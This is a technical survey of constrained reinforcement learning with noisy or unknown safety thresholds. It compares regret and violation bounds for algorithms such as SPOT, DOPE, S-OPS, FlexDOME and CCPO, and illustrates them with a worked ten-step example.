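An agent that keeps receiving readings makes smaller errors as it goes. Suppose it gets one reading between 0 and 10 per episode, with a fixed mean α. By Hoeffding's inequality, the average of t readings has a margin of error of

10 · √(ln(2T/δ) / (2t)),

which holds in all T episodes at once with probability at least 1 − δ. A cautious agent adds this margin to its estimate. The estimate may already be too high by as much as the margin, so the working threshold exceeds α by at most two margins. Since 1 + 1/√2 + … + 1/√T is less than 2√T, the total reward lost is at most

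λ · 40 · √(ln(2T/δ) / 2) · √T.

A generous agent subtracts the margin, so its total shortfall in safety is at most the same sum without the factor λ. The table gives both bounds per episode for δ = 0.05.

| Episodes | Margin in the last episode | Reward lost by a cautious agent, at most | Shortfall of a generous agent, at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.73 | 2.50 | 2.91 |
| 10,000 | 0.25 | 0.87 | 1.02 |
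| 100,000 | 0.09 | 0.30 | 0.35 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.12 |

With 95 per cent probability, in every episode the cautious agent meets the safety threshold and the generous agent earns at least as much reward as the best safe policy. Uncertainty about the threshold therefore affects the cautious agent only through lost reward and the generous agent only through violations.

The bound doesn't depend on the number of states or actions, because the agent estimates a single number and gets a reading of it whichever states it visits. A larger CMDP can still increase the reward lost to caution if its multiplier is larger, or if its horizon is longer, which widens the threshold's range.

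The actual loss is usually about half the bound, because the estimate's error tends to be much smaller than its margin. Hoeffding's margin is also wider than most noise requires. If the noise were known to be normal with a standard deviation of 1, the margin could be one fifth as wide, and the bound for 10,000 episodes would drop from 0.87 to 0.17.

### Why the cost cannot grow more slowly than √T

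A better estimator can reduce these constants but not the √T growth. The proof uses two thresholds that the agent cannot reliably tell apart. *Constrained Online Learning with Noisy Constraint Values* (Aggarwal, 2026) gives such a proof for a general constraint observed through noise. A simpler calculation, not taken from that paper, shows the idea in the ten-step example.

Suppose the readings have normal noise with a standard deviation of 1, and α is either 5.00 or 5.01. The average of 10,000 readings has a standard error of 0.01. Even an agent that knows α is one of these two values will therefore guess wrong at least 31 per cent of the time for at least one of them.

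Now consider the agent's total safety over 10,000 episodes, which should be 50,000 or 50,100:

- If the total is below 50,050 and α is 5.01, the agent's weak violation is more than 50.
- If the total is 50,050 or more and α is 5.00, the agent has collected at least 50 units of safety too many, and its regret is at least 6/7 · 50, or about 43.

Whatever the agent does, one of these failures has at least a 31 per cent chance of occurring under the corresponding threshold. For T episodes, the same argument works with two thresholds 1/√T apart, so the violation or the regret reaches about √T/2. This happens even though the multiplier is only 6/7 and the all-slow policy has a safety margin of almost 4.

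An agent can match this order without a good estimate of the threshold, because regret and weak violation both allow errors to cancel. If it enforces the latest reading in each episode, its total safety over 10,000 episodes typically differs from the target by about 100. But strong violation counts only the shortfalls, which average 0.4 per episode and total about 4,000. An agent that enforces the average of all its readings has a strong violation of about 80.

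Regret and violation also need not both grow as √T. Ben Yahmed and colleagues show this for their platform, which knows the required revenues but has to learn what each provider's content earns. Their optimistic algorithm, OLP, has regret that grows only as a power of log T and violation of order √T. Their pessimistic algorithm, OPLP, has these rates swapped. Both measures count only the bad rounds, so good rounds cannot offset them. A lower bound in the same paper shows that this dependence on T is the best possible in general.

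### When the price of the threshold has no limit

Aggarwal's lower bound is slightly higher than √T because its multiplier can grow with the length of the run. In the units used here, an agent chooses a speed x between 0 and 1, earns x, and has a safety of k(1 − x), where k is a small known number. The threshold is either 0, which permits every speed, or k, which permits only standing still. The agent observes the threshold with normal noise of standard deviation σ. The two thresholds differ by k, but the best rewards differ by 1, so the best reward falls by 1/k per unit increase in the threshold.

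The proof uses the agent's average caution z, which is the mean of 1 − x over the run. E₀ and E_k denote expected values under the two thresholds.

- If the threshold is 0, the expected regret is T · E₀[z], so the agent should have a z near 0.
- If the threshold is k, the expected violation is kT · (1 − E_k[z]), so the agent should have a z near 1.
- The agent sees nearly the same readings in both cases, which limits how differently it can behave. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, E_k[z] is at most exp(Tk²/(2σ²)) · √(E₀[z]).

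Suppose an algorithm guarantees an expected violation of at most B in every case. For k = 2B/T, the second point makes E_k[z] at least 1/2. The third point then gives

regret ≥ (T/4) · exp(−4B² / (σ²T)).

With σ = 1 and 10,000 episodes, an agent that keeps its violation below 100 has a regret of at least 46 in the worst case. With a million episodes and a violation below 1,000, this lower bound is about 4,600. An agent with a violation of order √T therefore has a worst-case regret proportional to T. To keep its regret at order √T, the agent must allow a violation of order √(T log T). Aggarwal measures violation by the largest total shortfall over any stretch of consecutive rounds, but the result also holds for the final total.

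The additional logarithm requires k to shrink as T grows. The multiplier 1/k is then unbounded, and when the threshold is k, no policy satisfies the constraint with slack. Aggarwal's algorithm LEDGER achieves both orders without a Slater condition, so the lack of one adds only this logarithm in this setting.

### SPOT's two guarantees

In practice, a learner also has to estimate transitions, rewards and safety scores. Zuo and He analyse two versions of SPOT for this full problem. The pessimistic version adds the margin of error to the estimated threshold, and the optimistic version subtracts it.

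In the theorems, S, A and H are again the numbers of states, actions and steps, m is the number of constraints, N is the number of transitions with non-zero probability, and γ is the share of past episodes in SPOT's window. The theorems use two Slater ratios: ρ, for which the strictly safe policy must exceed the pessimistic thresholds, and ρ′, for which it must exceed the optimistic ones.

Write C for (√N + H) · H²SA, which doesn't grow with T. In the third version of the paper, Zuo and He prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, and up to constants and logarithms, the pessimistic version satisfies

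regret ≤ √(SNH⁴T) + (1 + mρ) · √(SAH⁴T/γ) + C,

violation ≤ (1 + 1/ρ) · √m · (√(SNH⁴T) + C) + m · √(SAH⁴T/γ).

The optimistic version satisfies

regret ≤ √(SNH⁴T) + (1 + mρ′) · √(H⁴T) + C,

violation ≤ (1 + 1/ρ′) · √m · (√(SNH⁴T) + C) + m · √(H⁴T) + √(mSAH⁴T/γ) + √(mSAH²).

The bounds are on weak violations and require the threshold means to stay fixed. The last term of the optimistic violation bound is √(mSAH²) in the theorem but √m · SAH² at the end of the proof. With 40 state-action pairs, ten steps and one constraint, the two terms are about 63 and 4,000. The calculation in the proof supports the larger term. Neither term grows with T.

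All four bounds grow as √T, like those for a known threshold. The two-threshold argument implies that no algorithm can improve on this order for regret and violation together. The optimistic regret bound has the same form as the one Efroni and colleagues proved for OptPrimalDual-CMDP with a known threshold.

Caution multiplies the second term of the regret bound by √(SA/γ), assuming equal Slater ratios. For 40 state-action pairs, this factor is 6.3 if SPOT uses all past episodes (γ = 1) and 12.6 if it uses only the latest quarter (γ = 1/4). The theorem slightly overstates the increase because, in the proof, the factor applies only to the mρ part of 1 + mρ. With one constraint and ρ = 6/7, caution multiplies the term by 3.9 for γ = 1 and by 6.8 for γ = 1/4.

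The isolated calculation had no such factor because the agent there pooled all its readings. SPOT averages separately for each state-action pair, which introduces √(SA), and its step thresholds, each as large as H, introduce another factor of H. For 40 pairs and ten steps, the threshold error in SPOT's bound is therefore on the order of 63 times as large as for a single pooled threshold.

### Where the threshold error enters the proof

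Zuo and He derive the regret and violation bounds from one inequality. They take a fixed price λ between 0 and the cap on the multiplier, and bound

regret + λ · violation

by a sum of five terms. For one constraint, let w_t be the working threshold in episode t and λ_t the multiplier at that time. The terms are:

- **(a) The policy's gap to the optimum.** This is the true Lagrangian value of the best policy minus the estimated value of the agent's policy, both at the price λ_t. The first uses the true threshold and the second the working threshold, so the term contains λ_t · (w_t − α).
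- **(b) Errors in the estimated shortfall, multiplied by λ.** The agent overestimates safety, which raises this term. It also uses w_t instead of α, which contributes λ · (α − w_t).
- **(c) Overestimated rewards.** The agent acts on optimistic reward estimates, and the term adds up how far they exceed the truth.
- **(d) Movement of the multiplier.** Larger steps make the multiplier overshoot more. The term is the sum of the squared estimated shortfalls, multiplied by half the step size.
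- **(e) The multiplier's starting point.** The multiplier starts at zero and may have to travel as far as λ. The term is λ² divided by twice the step size.

Increasing the step size makes one of terms (d) and (e) larger and the other smaller. Zuo and He set the step size to ρ/√(mH²T), which keeps both terms at order √T.

The threshold appears only in (a) and (b). Zuo and He bound its two contributions separately, but adding them gives a simpler expression, the sum over all episodes of

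(λ_t − λ) · (w_t − α).

Setting λ to zero to bound regret leaves the term λ_t · (w_t − α). A generous threshold makes this term negative, so it can be dropped. With a cautious threshold, the term is positive and at most the cap on the multiplier times two margins of error. Summing it over the run produces the factor √(SA/γ).

Setting λ to its cap, ρ, gives a bound on regret plus ρ times violation. Regret may be negative, so the bound on this sum does not by itself limit violation. But the true multiplier limits how much reward the agent can gain per unit of violation. If the cap is at least twice the true multiplier, violation is at most a constant times the bound on the sum, divided by ρ.

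### Does caution reduce violations?

Zuo and He conclude that, compared with a known threshold, pessimistic thresholds "yield lower violations but higher reward regret", and that optimistic ones do the opposite. For a single threshold with everything else known, a pessimistic choice reduces violations. But SPOT's violation bounds don't establish this, because the pessimistic and optimistic bounds are both of order √T and the pessimistic one isn't always smaller.

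With equal Slater ratios, the pessimistic and optimistic violation bounds differ only in their last terms. For one constraint, 40 state-action pairs and γ = 1, these terms are about 6.3 · H²√T in the pessimistic bound and 7.3 · H²√T in the optimistic one. For four constraints, they are about 25 · H²√T and 17 · H²√T, because the threshold error grows with the number of constraints m in the pessimistic bound but only with √m in the optimistic one. With two or more constraints, the pessimistic bound is larger.

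Raising the working threshold cannot by itself make a policy less safe, so this increase must come from the proof. The error of a cautious threshold enters through term (a) as lost reward, but Zuo and He bound the sum of regret and violation, then use that bound for violation alone. They also drop the cautious threshold's negative contribution to term (b), which would have offset the loss.

Keeping that contribution improves the result. With λ = ρ, the expression (λ_t − λ) · (w_t − α) is never positive for a cautious threshold, because λ_t cannot exceed the cap. With one constraint, the threshold error then disappears from the pessimistic violation bound, which takes the same form as for a known threshold. A generous threshold makes the expression positive, so its error remains. This derivation is not in the paper, but for a single constraint it supports part of Zuo and He's conclusion, that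 caution does not worsen the violation bound while generosity adds a term to it. With several constraints, the threshold errors of the other constraints remain.

Even the improved bounds do not prove that cautious SPOT violates the constraint less than generous SPOT. An upper bound only caps the total, which may be far lower. If one algorithm has a bound of 1,000 and another a bound of 2,000, the second may still have the smaller total on every problem. Ranking the two versions would require a lower bound for one that exceeds the upper bound for the other, or a direct comparison on the same problems. Zuo and He report no experiments.

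The terms that both versions share may also matter more than the threshold. In a CMDP with 10 states and 4 actions, N is at least 40, because each state-action pair leads to at least one next state. The first term of both regret bounds is then at least 20 · H²√T. With one constraint, γ = 1 and a Slater ratio of 6/7, a cautious threshold raises the second term from 1.9 to 11.7 · H²√T, so the whole bound grows by less than half. In a ten-step episode, an agent can lose at most 10. With N = 40, the regret bound per episode stays above that maximum until about 60,000 episodes with a generous threshold and 110,000 with a cautious one. These figures leave out constants and logarithms, which would raise them.

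### Two Slater ratios and one cap

A wider margin around the estimated threshold raises ρ and lowers ρ′, although the comparison so far has treated them as equal. Suppose the estimated threshold in the ten-step example is correct and the margin is 1. The pessimistic threshold is then 6, and the all-slow policy exceeds it by 3, so ρ is 3.43/3, or 1.14. The optimistic threshold is 4, and the same policy exceeds it by 5, so ρ′ is 0.69. With a margin of 3, ρ is 3.43 and ρ′ is 0.49. With a margin of 4 or more, no policy exceeds the pessimistic threshold, so ρ does not exist.

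A higher ratio ρ raises the regret bound through the factor 1 + mρ but lowers the violation bound through the factor 1 + 1/ρ. With a margin of 3, the second factor is 1.3 for the cautious agent and 3.0 for the generous one. The ratio enters the violation bound as the cap on the multiplier, and a higher cap lets the agent penalize violations more heavily. A generous agent could use the same cap and get the same factor, so this difference is not evidence that caution improves safety.

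The generous agent needs a higher cap than ρ′. In the example, going fast is better whenever the multiplier is below 6/7. If the agent caps its multiplier at 0.69, it will learn to always go fast, and its safety will fall short by 3 in every episode. Its violation then grows in proportion to T, which contradicts the optimistic theorem. The proof excludes this case by requiring a cap of at least twice the true multiplier, but the definition of ρ′ does not guarantee this. The pessimistic ratio of 1.14 also fails this requirement, though it is above 6/7.

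Using the same cap for both versions solves the problem, provided the cap is at least twice the multiplier at the true threshold. Both versions then have the same factors 1 + mρ and 1 + 1/ρ, so their bounds differ only in how the threshold error enters. But the agent has to choose the cap without knowing α. Suppose it knows only that α is at most 7 and that the all-slow policy has a safety of 9. Its safety margin is then at least 2, so the multiplier is at most H/2 = 5 and the agent needs a cap of 10. If it knew the true multiplier, a cap of 12/7 would be enough. With one constraint, using 10 instead of 12/7 raises the factor 1 + mρ in the regret bound from 2.7 to 11.

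## Keeping every episode safe, not only the average

SPOT's √T violation bounds do not limit the number of unsafe episodes, because they apply to weak violation, where an overly cautious episode cancels an unsafe one. A √T bound on strong violation would be better but still loose. In the ten-step example with α = 5, a total violation of 100 over 10,000 episodes allows 33 episodes at full speed, each 3 units short, or a shortfall of 0.01 in every episode.

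An algorithm can make individual episodes safer by enforcing a stricter threshold than the true one. The difference between the two thresholds is the buffer. A constant buffer of 0.5 would permanently reduce reward by 0.43 per episode, so the buffer has to shrink as the agent's estimates improve. If it shrinks too fast, it no longer covers the remaining errors in those estimates.

### Starting from a policy known to be safe

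Liu and colleagues guarantee zero violation, with high probability, if the agent knows one strictly safe policy and its average safety. This policy is the baseline, and d is the amount by which its safety exceeds α. Their algorithm, OptPess-LP, leaves α unchanged and builds the buffer into the safety scores. It lowers the estimated score of each state and action by

(1 + HS) · √(Z/n),

where n is the number of visits to that state and action at that step and Z is a logarithmic factor. The 1 covers the error in the score itself. The HS covers errors in the transition probabilities, because there are S possible next states, and a wrong probability for any of them can distort up to H units of later safety.

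Before each episode, the agent adds up the baseline's lowered scores. If the total is no higher than α + d/2, it follows the baseline. Otherwise it solves a linear programme to find the policy with the highest optimistic reward among those whose lowered total is at least α.

The optimal policy usually meets the threshold exactly, so its lowered total is below α and the agent cannot use it yet. The agent can use a mixture of the optimal policy and the baseline, but the mixture gets less reward. To compensate, Liu and colleagues add a reward bonus that grows as 1/d, which is large enough that the chosen policy's estimated reward is never below the optimal policy's true reward. The regret is of order (H³/d) · √(S³AT), ignoring logarithmic factors and a term that does not grow with T.

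The term that does not grow with T can be large. Suppose the ten-step example runs for 100,000 episodes, with δ = 0.05 and the all-slow policy as the baseline, so that d = 4. By the paper's formulas, the agent goes slow at every step for about the first 61,000 episodes and loses about 210,000 units of reward. By then it has never tried a fast step, and the margin for an untried action is so wide that the agent is allowed to go fast on only 0.4 per cent of the steps.

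*DOPE* (Bura, HasanzadeZonuzy and colleagues, 2021) shortens this wait. Its algorithm, Doubly Optimistic and Pessimistic Exploration, also needs a baseline whose safety the agent knows and lowers the safety scores. But besides giving a reward bonus for rarely tried actions, it adds a second kind of optimism by planning with the most favourable transition probabilities the data allow.

Favourable transition probabilities could make an unsafe policy look safe. The lowered scores prevent this because they allow for the largest difference that the choice of transition probabilities can make to a policy's safety. With probability at least 1 − 5δ, every policy the agent uses meets the threshold.

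DOPE follows the baseline for on the order of S²AH⁴/d² episodes. Its regret bound is of order (SH³/d) · √(AT), smaller than the bound for OptPess-LP by a factor of √S. In the ten-step example, the condition in the proof ends the baseline phase after about 4,100 episodes instead of 61,000. The main reason is that DOPE uses the empirical Bernstein inequality to set the margin for transitions. With a single state, the next state never varies, so this margin shrinks as 1/n rather than 1/√n.

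Liu and colleagues reported no experiments, so Bura and colleagues implemented OptPess-LP and compared it with DOPE over 20 runs. In one simulation, the agent streams media to a device. At each of ten steps it chooses a fast service, which delivers a packet 90 per cent of the time, or a slow one, which does so 10 per cent of the time. It tries to keep a queue of up to 20 packets from emptying, but may use the fast service on at most five steps on average. If a slow step scores 1 for safety and a fast step scores 0, the threshold is 5 and the baseline has a safety of 9, as in the ten-step example.

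Neither DOPE nor OptPess-LP violated the constraint. DOPE's regret grew linearly at first and then slowed to √T growth, while OptPess-LP's was still growing linearly because it had not explored enough. OptCMDP, Efroni and colleagues' algorithm, which has no buffer, reached √T growth soonest but violated the constraint heavily. A simulation with three states and six-step episodes showed the same pattern. Less cautious baselines lowered DOPE's regret only moderately.

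### When the agent only knows that a safe policy exists

A second algorithm by Liu and colleagues, OptPess-PrimalDual, does not need a baseline. It assumes that some policy exceeds the threshold α by a known margin d, but not that the agent knows which one. It uses optimistic estimates of both rewards and safety scores, and it enforces a stricter threshold, α + ε_t, where the buffer ε_t shrinks roughly as 1/√t. Early on, this threshold may be too high for any policy to meet. The algorithm can still continue, because the Lagrangian has a best policy for any value of the multiplier.

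This buffer only has to cover the sum of all errors. Suppose total violation without it would be at most √T. Since 1/√t sums to about 2√T, a buffer of 0.5/√t adds up to about √T and cancels the violation. Over 10,000 episodes in the ten-step example, the buffer reduces total reward by about 86 units. Liu and colleagues use this approach to prove that total violation stays below a constant independent of T, with regret of the same order as for OptPess-LP.

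The constant applies to weak violation, so the agent may still alternate between unsafe and overly cautious episodes. It can also be very large. With the paper's buffer and δ = 0.05, the working threshold in the ten-step example stays above 9, the highest safety any policy can reach, until about episode 760,000.

### Mixing in the baseline by chance

*Learning Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, in which an opponent sets the rewards, introduced a way to explore from the first episode. Its algorithm S-OPS (Safe Optimistic Policy Search) selects a candidate policy using optimistic estimates and computes ℓ, a lower confidence bound on the candidate's safety. If ℓ is below α, the agent follows the baseline, whose safety is b, with probability

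(α − ℓ) / (b − ℓ),

and the candidate otherwise. It draws once, before the episode starts. In the ten-step example with b = 9 and ℓ = 3, it follows the baseline in a third of episodes, and its average safety is at least 1/3 · 9 + 2/3 · 3 = 5. Even when it knows nothing about the candidate and ℓ is 0, it can try the candidate in four episodes out of nine.

The zero-violation guarantee holds only for the average over this draw. In the other two thirds of episodes, the agent follows a candidate whose average safety may be only 3, and these episodes still count as safe. For a car, this is weaker protection than the term "hard constraint" suggests. By Altman's lemma, there is an ordinary policy with the same averages that would have a safety of at least 5 every time, but computing it exactly requires the true transition probabilities.

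The original analysis gave S-OPS a regret of order √T/d² for d below 1. Zuo and Stradi (2026), in *Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints*, prove √T/d for the same algorithm. Their proof starts from the mixing rule. If the agent follows the baseline with probability p, then, for one constraint,

p · d = (1 − p) · (α − ℓ).

The factor 1 − p is also the probability that the agent follows the candidate and collects data about it. The agent therefore uses the baseline often only when ℓ is low, and each time it follows the candidate instead, the new data help raise ℓ. Over the whole run, the expected number of baseline episodes is at most the total estimation error along the paths the agent actually takes, divided by d. The earlier proof left out the factor 1 − p, so its bound was larger by another factor of 1/d.

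A baseline that barely meets the threshold still makes √T/d large, even if much safer policies exist. Zuo and Stradi therefore propose MA-OPS (Margin-Adaptive Optimistic Policy Search), which first looks for a better baseline. Let D be the largest margin by which any policy exceeds the threshold. MA-OPS finds a policy with a margin of at least D/2 after on the order of 1/(dD) episodes, all of them safe, and then runs S-OPS with this policy as the baseline. The table compares the bounds, omitting logarithms and the size of the problem. CV-OPS, from the same paper as S-OPS, starts without a baseline and learns one, with some violations during the search.

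| Algorithm | Known at the start | Strong violation | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| S-OPS | A policy with margin d | 0 | √T/d |
| MA-OPS | A policy with margin d | 0 | √T/D + 1/(dD) |
| CV-OPS | No safe policy | 1/D⁴ | √T/min(D, D²) + 1/D⁴ |

Suppose that in the ten-step example the only policy the agent knows has a safety of 5.1, so d is 0.1 and D is 4. For 10,000 episodes, √T/d is 1,000, while the expression for MA-OPS is about 28. Zuo and Stradi also prove a lower bound of the same form, so no algorithm that keeps every episode safe can improve on MA-OPS's dependence on T, d and D by more than logarithmic factors.

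### A buffer that covers each episode separately

FlexDOME, the algorithm of Zuo and colleagues, aims for low strong violation without a baseline. From some point on, its buffer must exceed the error in every episode, not just cover the sum of the errors, because caution in one episode cannot make up for a shortfall in another.

The proof bounds the shortfall in episode t by the sum of four errors minus the buffer, or by zero if the buffer is larger. The effect of the starting policy fades as t^(−1/2), and the error from finite update steps fades as t^(−1/3). Estimation errors fade only as t^(−1/6), up to logarithms. The fourth error comes from two terms that FlexDOME adds to the Lagrangian to damp the multiplier's swings: a bonus for randomness in the policy and a penalty on the squared multiplier. These also fade as t^(−1/6).

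The buffer therefore has to shrink as t^(−1/6) too, with a large enough constant and logarithmic factor. Strong violation then stays constant up to logarithms, but the agent earns less reward because the buffer shrinks slowly. Over T episodes, the buffers add up to about 1.2 · T^(5/6) times their constant, so the regret bound is of order T^(5/6). With a hundred times as many episodes, this bound grows about 46-fold, compared with tenfold for a √T bound. An earlier algorithm by Müller and colleagues, which damps the swings in a similar way but has no buffer, has bounds of order T^0.93 on both strong regret and strong violation.

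"Constant" again means only that the bound does not grow with T. The proof begins with a phase in which the buffer exceeds half the safety margin, and allows a shortfall of up to H in each episode of that phase. For the ten-step example with δ = 0.05, the formula gives a phase of about 10²⁷ episodes.

Zuo and colleagues used a far smaller buffer in their experiments than their formula gives. They generated random CMDPs with 20 states, five actions and five steps, set the mean threshold at half the highest achievable safety, and ran 80,000 episodes for each of five random seeds. The formula's buffer would still be at least 4,900 in the last episode, although total safety cannot exceed 5. They multiplied it by 10⁻⁵, which leaves a buffer on the order of 0.05.

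With this setting, FlexDOME's violation per episode stayed close to zero, while the plain primal-dual method and a regularised competitor, UOpt-RPGPD, kept accumulating violations. When the threshold was fixed, FlexDOME had slightly more regret than UOpt-RPGPD. Larger buffers reduced violations further but increased regret. The experiments support the idea of a slowly shrinking buffer, but the theorem does not cover a buffer of that size.

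Zuo and colleagues also prove that, with suitable constant settings, the latest policy eventually meets the threshold exactly and is nearly optimal. The proof assumes that the agent knows the CMDP, so it covers oscillations in the updates but not estimation errors.

### Requiring safety only of the final policy

An agent that trains in a simulator can violate the constraint during training without harm, as long as the policy it returns is safe. *Sample Complexity Bounds for Linear Constrained MDPs with a Generative Model* (Liu, Yang and Vaswani, 2025) studies two versions of this goal. Under relaxed feasibility, the returned policy may lose up to ε of reward and fall short of the threshold by up to ε. Strict feasibility allows the same loss of reward but requires the policy to meet the threshold.

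One algorithm can achieve either relaxed or strict feasibility, depending on the working threshold it enforces. Let f bound the errors of its planning and evaluation steps. For relaxed feasibility, the algorithm enforces α − 2f and returns a policy with a safety of at least α − 6f. For strict feasibility, it enforces α + 4f and returns a policy with a safety of at least α. With α = 5 and f = 0.1, the two working thresholds are 4.8 and 5.4. The strict version also requires f to be at most D/6, so that the raised threshold remains achievable.

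*Near-Optimal Sample Complexity for Online Constrained MDPs* shifts the threshold in the same directions for an agent that learns by acting. Up to logarithmic factors, the agent needs SAH³/ε² episodes for relaxed feasibility and SAH⁵/(ε²D²) for strict feasibility. The relaxed figure matches the lower bound for unconstrained learning, so adding a constraint that the agent may slightly violate increases the number of episodes needed by at most logarithmic factors.

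Strict feasibility takes H²/D² times as many episodes. By the Slater condition, a buffer of κ can reduce the reward by up to Hκ/D. To lose no more than ε, the agent must keep its buffer below εD/H, which is possible only if its estimates are about that accurate. The number of episodes grows with the inverse square of the allowed estimation error, which gives the factor of H²/D².

Halving the safety margin thus quadruples the number of episodes in the bound. In the ten-step example, the factor is 6.25 at α = 5 (D = 4) and 10,000 at α = 8.9 (D = 0.1). The example does not become that much harder, because the multiplier is 6/7 at both thresholds. But the strict bound matches a lower bound for discounted CMDPs with a simulator, so other problems with a small margin do need that much data.

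### When the threshold is itself an estimate

Of the algorithms above, only FlexDOME is designed for an unknown threshold. It enforces the average of all past threshold readings plus the buffer. The buffer already allows for errors in that average, so FlexDOME adds no separate margin for the threshold. The buffer's size depends on a constant that combines the sources of estimation error. In the ten-step example, the threshold contributes only 45 of the constant's total of about 35,300. In the experiments, FlexDOME performed almost as well as a version given the true threshold.

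Even FlexDOME needs a lower bound on D in advance, because it caps the multiplier at 4H/D and uses D in the formula for the buffer.

For algorithms that rely on a baseline, the extension to an unknown threshold is a direct derivation from the definitions and not a result from these papers. Write u_t for the highest plausible threshold, which is the estimate after t readings plus its margin of error. Two conditions replace the original ones:

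- A new policy is acceptable if its safety, after subtracting the margin of error for safety, is at least u_t.
- A baseline counts as safe only if its own safety is at least u_t.

If the threshold's interval and the safety intervals each hold with 95 per cent probability, both hold with at least 90 per cent probability. When both hold, every episode meets the true threshold.

The second condition can fail at the start. In the ten-step example, the threshold may lie anywhere between 0 and 10, so before the first reading the agent cannot be sure that even the all-slow policy, with a safety of 9, is safe. Suppose the agent gets one reading per episode, its estimate of the threshold is correct, and its margin must hold throughout 10,000 episodes with 95 per cent probability. If the threshold is 5, the agent can certify the all-slow policy after 41 readings. It would need 2,580 readings if the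 threshold were 8.5, and about 64,500 if it were 8.9, far more than the agent gets in 10,000 episodes.

The table shows what the agent can assume as it collects more readings. The last column applies the S-OPS mixing rule, with u_t in place of α, to a candidate with a lower safety bound of 3.

| Readings | Highest plausible threshold | Certain margin of the all-slow policy | Episodes spent on the baseline |
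|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 8.59 | 0.41 | 93% |
| 100 | 7.54 | 1.46 | 76% |
| 1,000 | 5.80 | 3.20 | 47% |
| 10,000 | 5.25 | 3.75 | 38% |
| Threshold known | 5 | 4 | 33% |

An algorithm that uses d must use the certain margin instead. After 100 readings, for example, this makes a reward bonus proportional to 1/d 2.7 times as large as with a known threshold. The effect fades within a few thousand episodes, so in the ten-step example an unknown threshold makes the algorithm more cautious mainly at the beginning of the run.

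The agent can avoid the uncertain start by using the all-slow policy, which is the safest policy in the example. If any policy meets the threshold, this one does. Assuming that the problem has a solution therefore means assuming that α is at most 9, so an agent that makes this assumption can rely on the all-slow policy from the first episode. A baseline with a safety of 7 earns more, 5.71 instead of 4, but the same assumption doesn't guarantee that it is safe, because α could be 8. While the threshold is uncertain, the agent should therefore fall back on the safest policy it knows.

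With several thresholds, there may be no single policy that is safest for every constraint. A car that slows down keeps a larger distance from the car in front but a smaller one from the car behind. Each baseline then has to pass a separate test for every threshold, and the constraint with the smallest guaranteed margin determines how much the agent can explore.

An agent that receives threshold readings at every step can also run OptPess-LP on the net scores (safety minus readings), with a known threshold of zero. The lowered net scores then account for errors in the readings automatically. But the algorithm still needs a baseline with positive net safety, which for the all-slow policy requires α to be below 9. Liu and colleagues remark that the agent does not need to know its baseline's exact safety. Knowing that α is below 9 is therefore enough for zero violation.

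If the threshold moves, the average lags behind it, and u_t must also cover that lag. With a lag of up to 0.5, u_t is 6.3 after 1,000 readings instead of 5.8. Whenever u_t rises, a baseline that passed the test earlier in the run must pass it again.

All these tests concern the mean threshold. If the constraint must hold for every draw, the agent has to compare the baseline with the highest threshold that can occur.

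## Policies for many thresholds, and thresholds chosen by trade-off

The algorithms with guarantees keep separate estimates for every state and action. A robot with continuous joint angles, or a language model, has too many of both, so researchers use neural networks instead. Most evidence that these networks respect a threshold is experimental. In most of this work, someone supplies the threshold or chooses it by weighing safety against reward, rather than having the agent estimate it.

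### Policies that take the threshold as an input

An agent that sees the threshold α before each episode needs a suitable policy for every value it may see. In the ten-step example, the right share of steps to go fast on is (9 − α)/7 for every threshold between 2 and 9. An agent that has learned this share for thresholds of 3, 5 and 7 can fit a straight line to find it for the others. Larger problems have no such simple formula, and training a separate policy for every threshold takes too much data.

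Yao, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Conditioned Policy Optimization for Versatile Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a single network that receives the threshold as an additional input. Their method, CCPO, collects data under only a few thresholds and fills in the rest in three steps:

- **Predict values for any threshold.** One network extracts features from the state and action, and another turns the threshold into a weight for each feature. The weighted sum predicts the total reward or cost still to come.
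- **Compute target policies.** For each threshold, CCPO solves a small convex problem to find a multiplier λ. It then raises the probability of actions with a high predicted total of reward plus λ times safety, much as primal-dual learning does, and limits how far the policy can move in one update.
- **Imitate the targets.** The policy network learns to reproduce the target policies for many thresholds at once, including thresholds under which the agent never collected data.

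The ten-step example shows why the method's first step can work. The reward still to come is the current step's reward plus the number of steps left times (0.4 + 0.6x), where x is the share of fast steps. The threshold matters only through x, so two features are enough: the current step's reward and the number of steps left. Yao and colleagues assume that the weights on the features are a polynomial in the threshold plus normally distributed noise. In the example, a straight line fits the weights perfectly for thresholds between 2 and 9, but that line fails below 2 because x stays at 1.

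The experiments tested CCPO on five simulated tasks with four robots. In the Circle tasks, a robot earns reward for running in a circle but must stay inside a region smaller than that circle. In the Run tasks, it earns reward for speed and incurs a cost for crossing a boundary or exceeding a speed limit. The experiments limit total cost, so a lower limit corresponds to a higher safety threshold. CCPO trained with limits of 20, 40 and 60, and the tests used 13 limits from 10 to 70. Ten of these were new, including four outside the training range.

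The table compares CCPO with two of the four baselines. V-SAC-Lag is a standard Lagrangian method that treats the threshold as part of the state. C-TRPO-Lag trains one policy for each training threshold and uses a weighted combination of the two policies with the nearest thresholds. Each cell gives the average reward, followed by the average cost above the threshold.

| Task | CCPO | V-SAC-Lag | C-TRPO-Lag |
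|---|---|---|---|
| Ball-Circle | 711 / 0.6 | 774 / 5.3 | 699 / 4.5 |
| Car-Circle | 406 / 1.6 | 332 / 12.2 | 461 / 7.8 |
| Drone-Circle | 631 / 0.3 | 694 / 13.2 | 381 / 6.6 |
| Drone-Run | 459 / 0.2 | 356 / 8.7 | 462 / 48.0 |
| Ant-Run | 661 / 3.1 | 616 / 8.5 | 630 / 0.2 |

CCPO had the smallest violations on four of the five tasks, and its results on the ten new limits were almost as good. On the fifth task, Ant-Run, C-TRPO-Lag was much safer than CCPO and earned only 5 per cent less reward. Yao and colleagues write that all the baselines generalise poorly on Ant-Run, but their own results contradict this. They also compared CCPO with a version of C-TRPO-Lag that was trained on six limits instead of three. The average violation was 0.7 for CCPO and 12.5 for C-TRPO-Lag, but this comparison leaves out Ant-Run.

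Combining two policies by averaging their actions can go badly wrong. If one policy steers left around an obstacle and the other steers right, the averaged action leads straight into it. Choosing one of the two policies at random before each episode avoids this, but it works only for thresholds between those used in training.

Both unusual parts of CCPO helped reduce violations. On Drone-Circle, the average violation rose from 0.3 to 8.7 without the first step's value prediction, and to 2.4 without the computed target policies. Yao and colleagues also prove a bound on violations that shrinks as the number of training thresholds grows. The bound depends on the polynomial assumption, and the errors are systematic near a bend like the one at 2.

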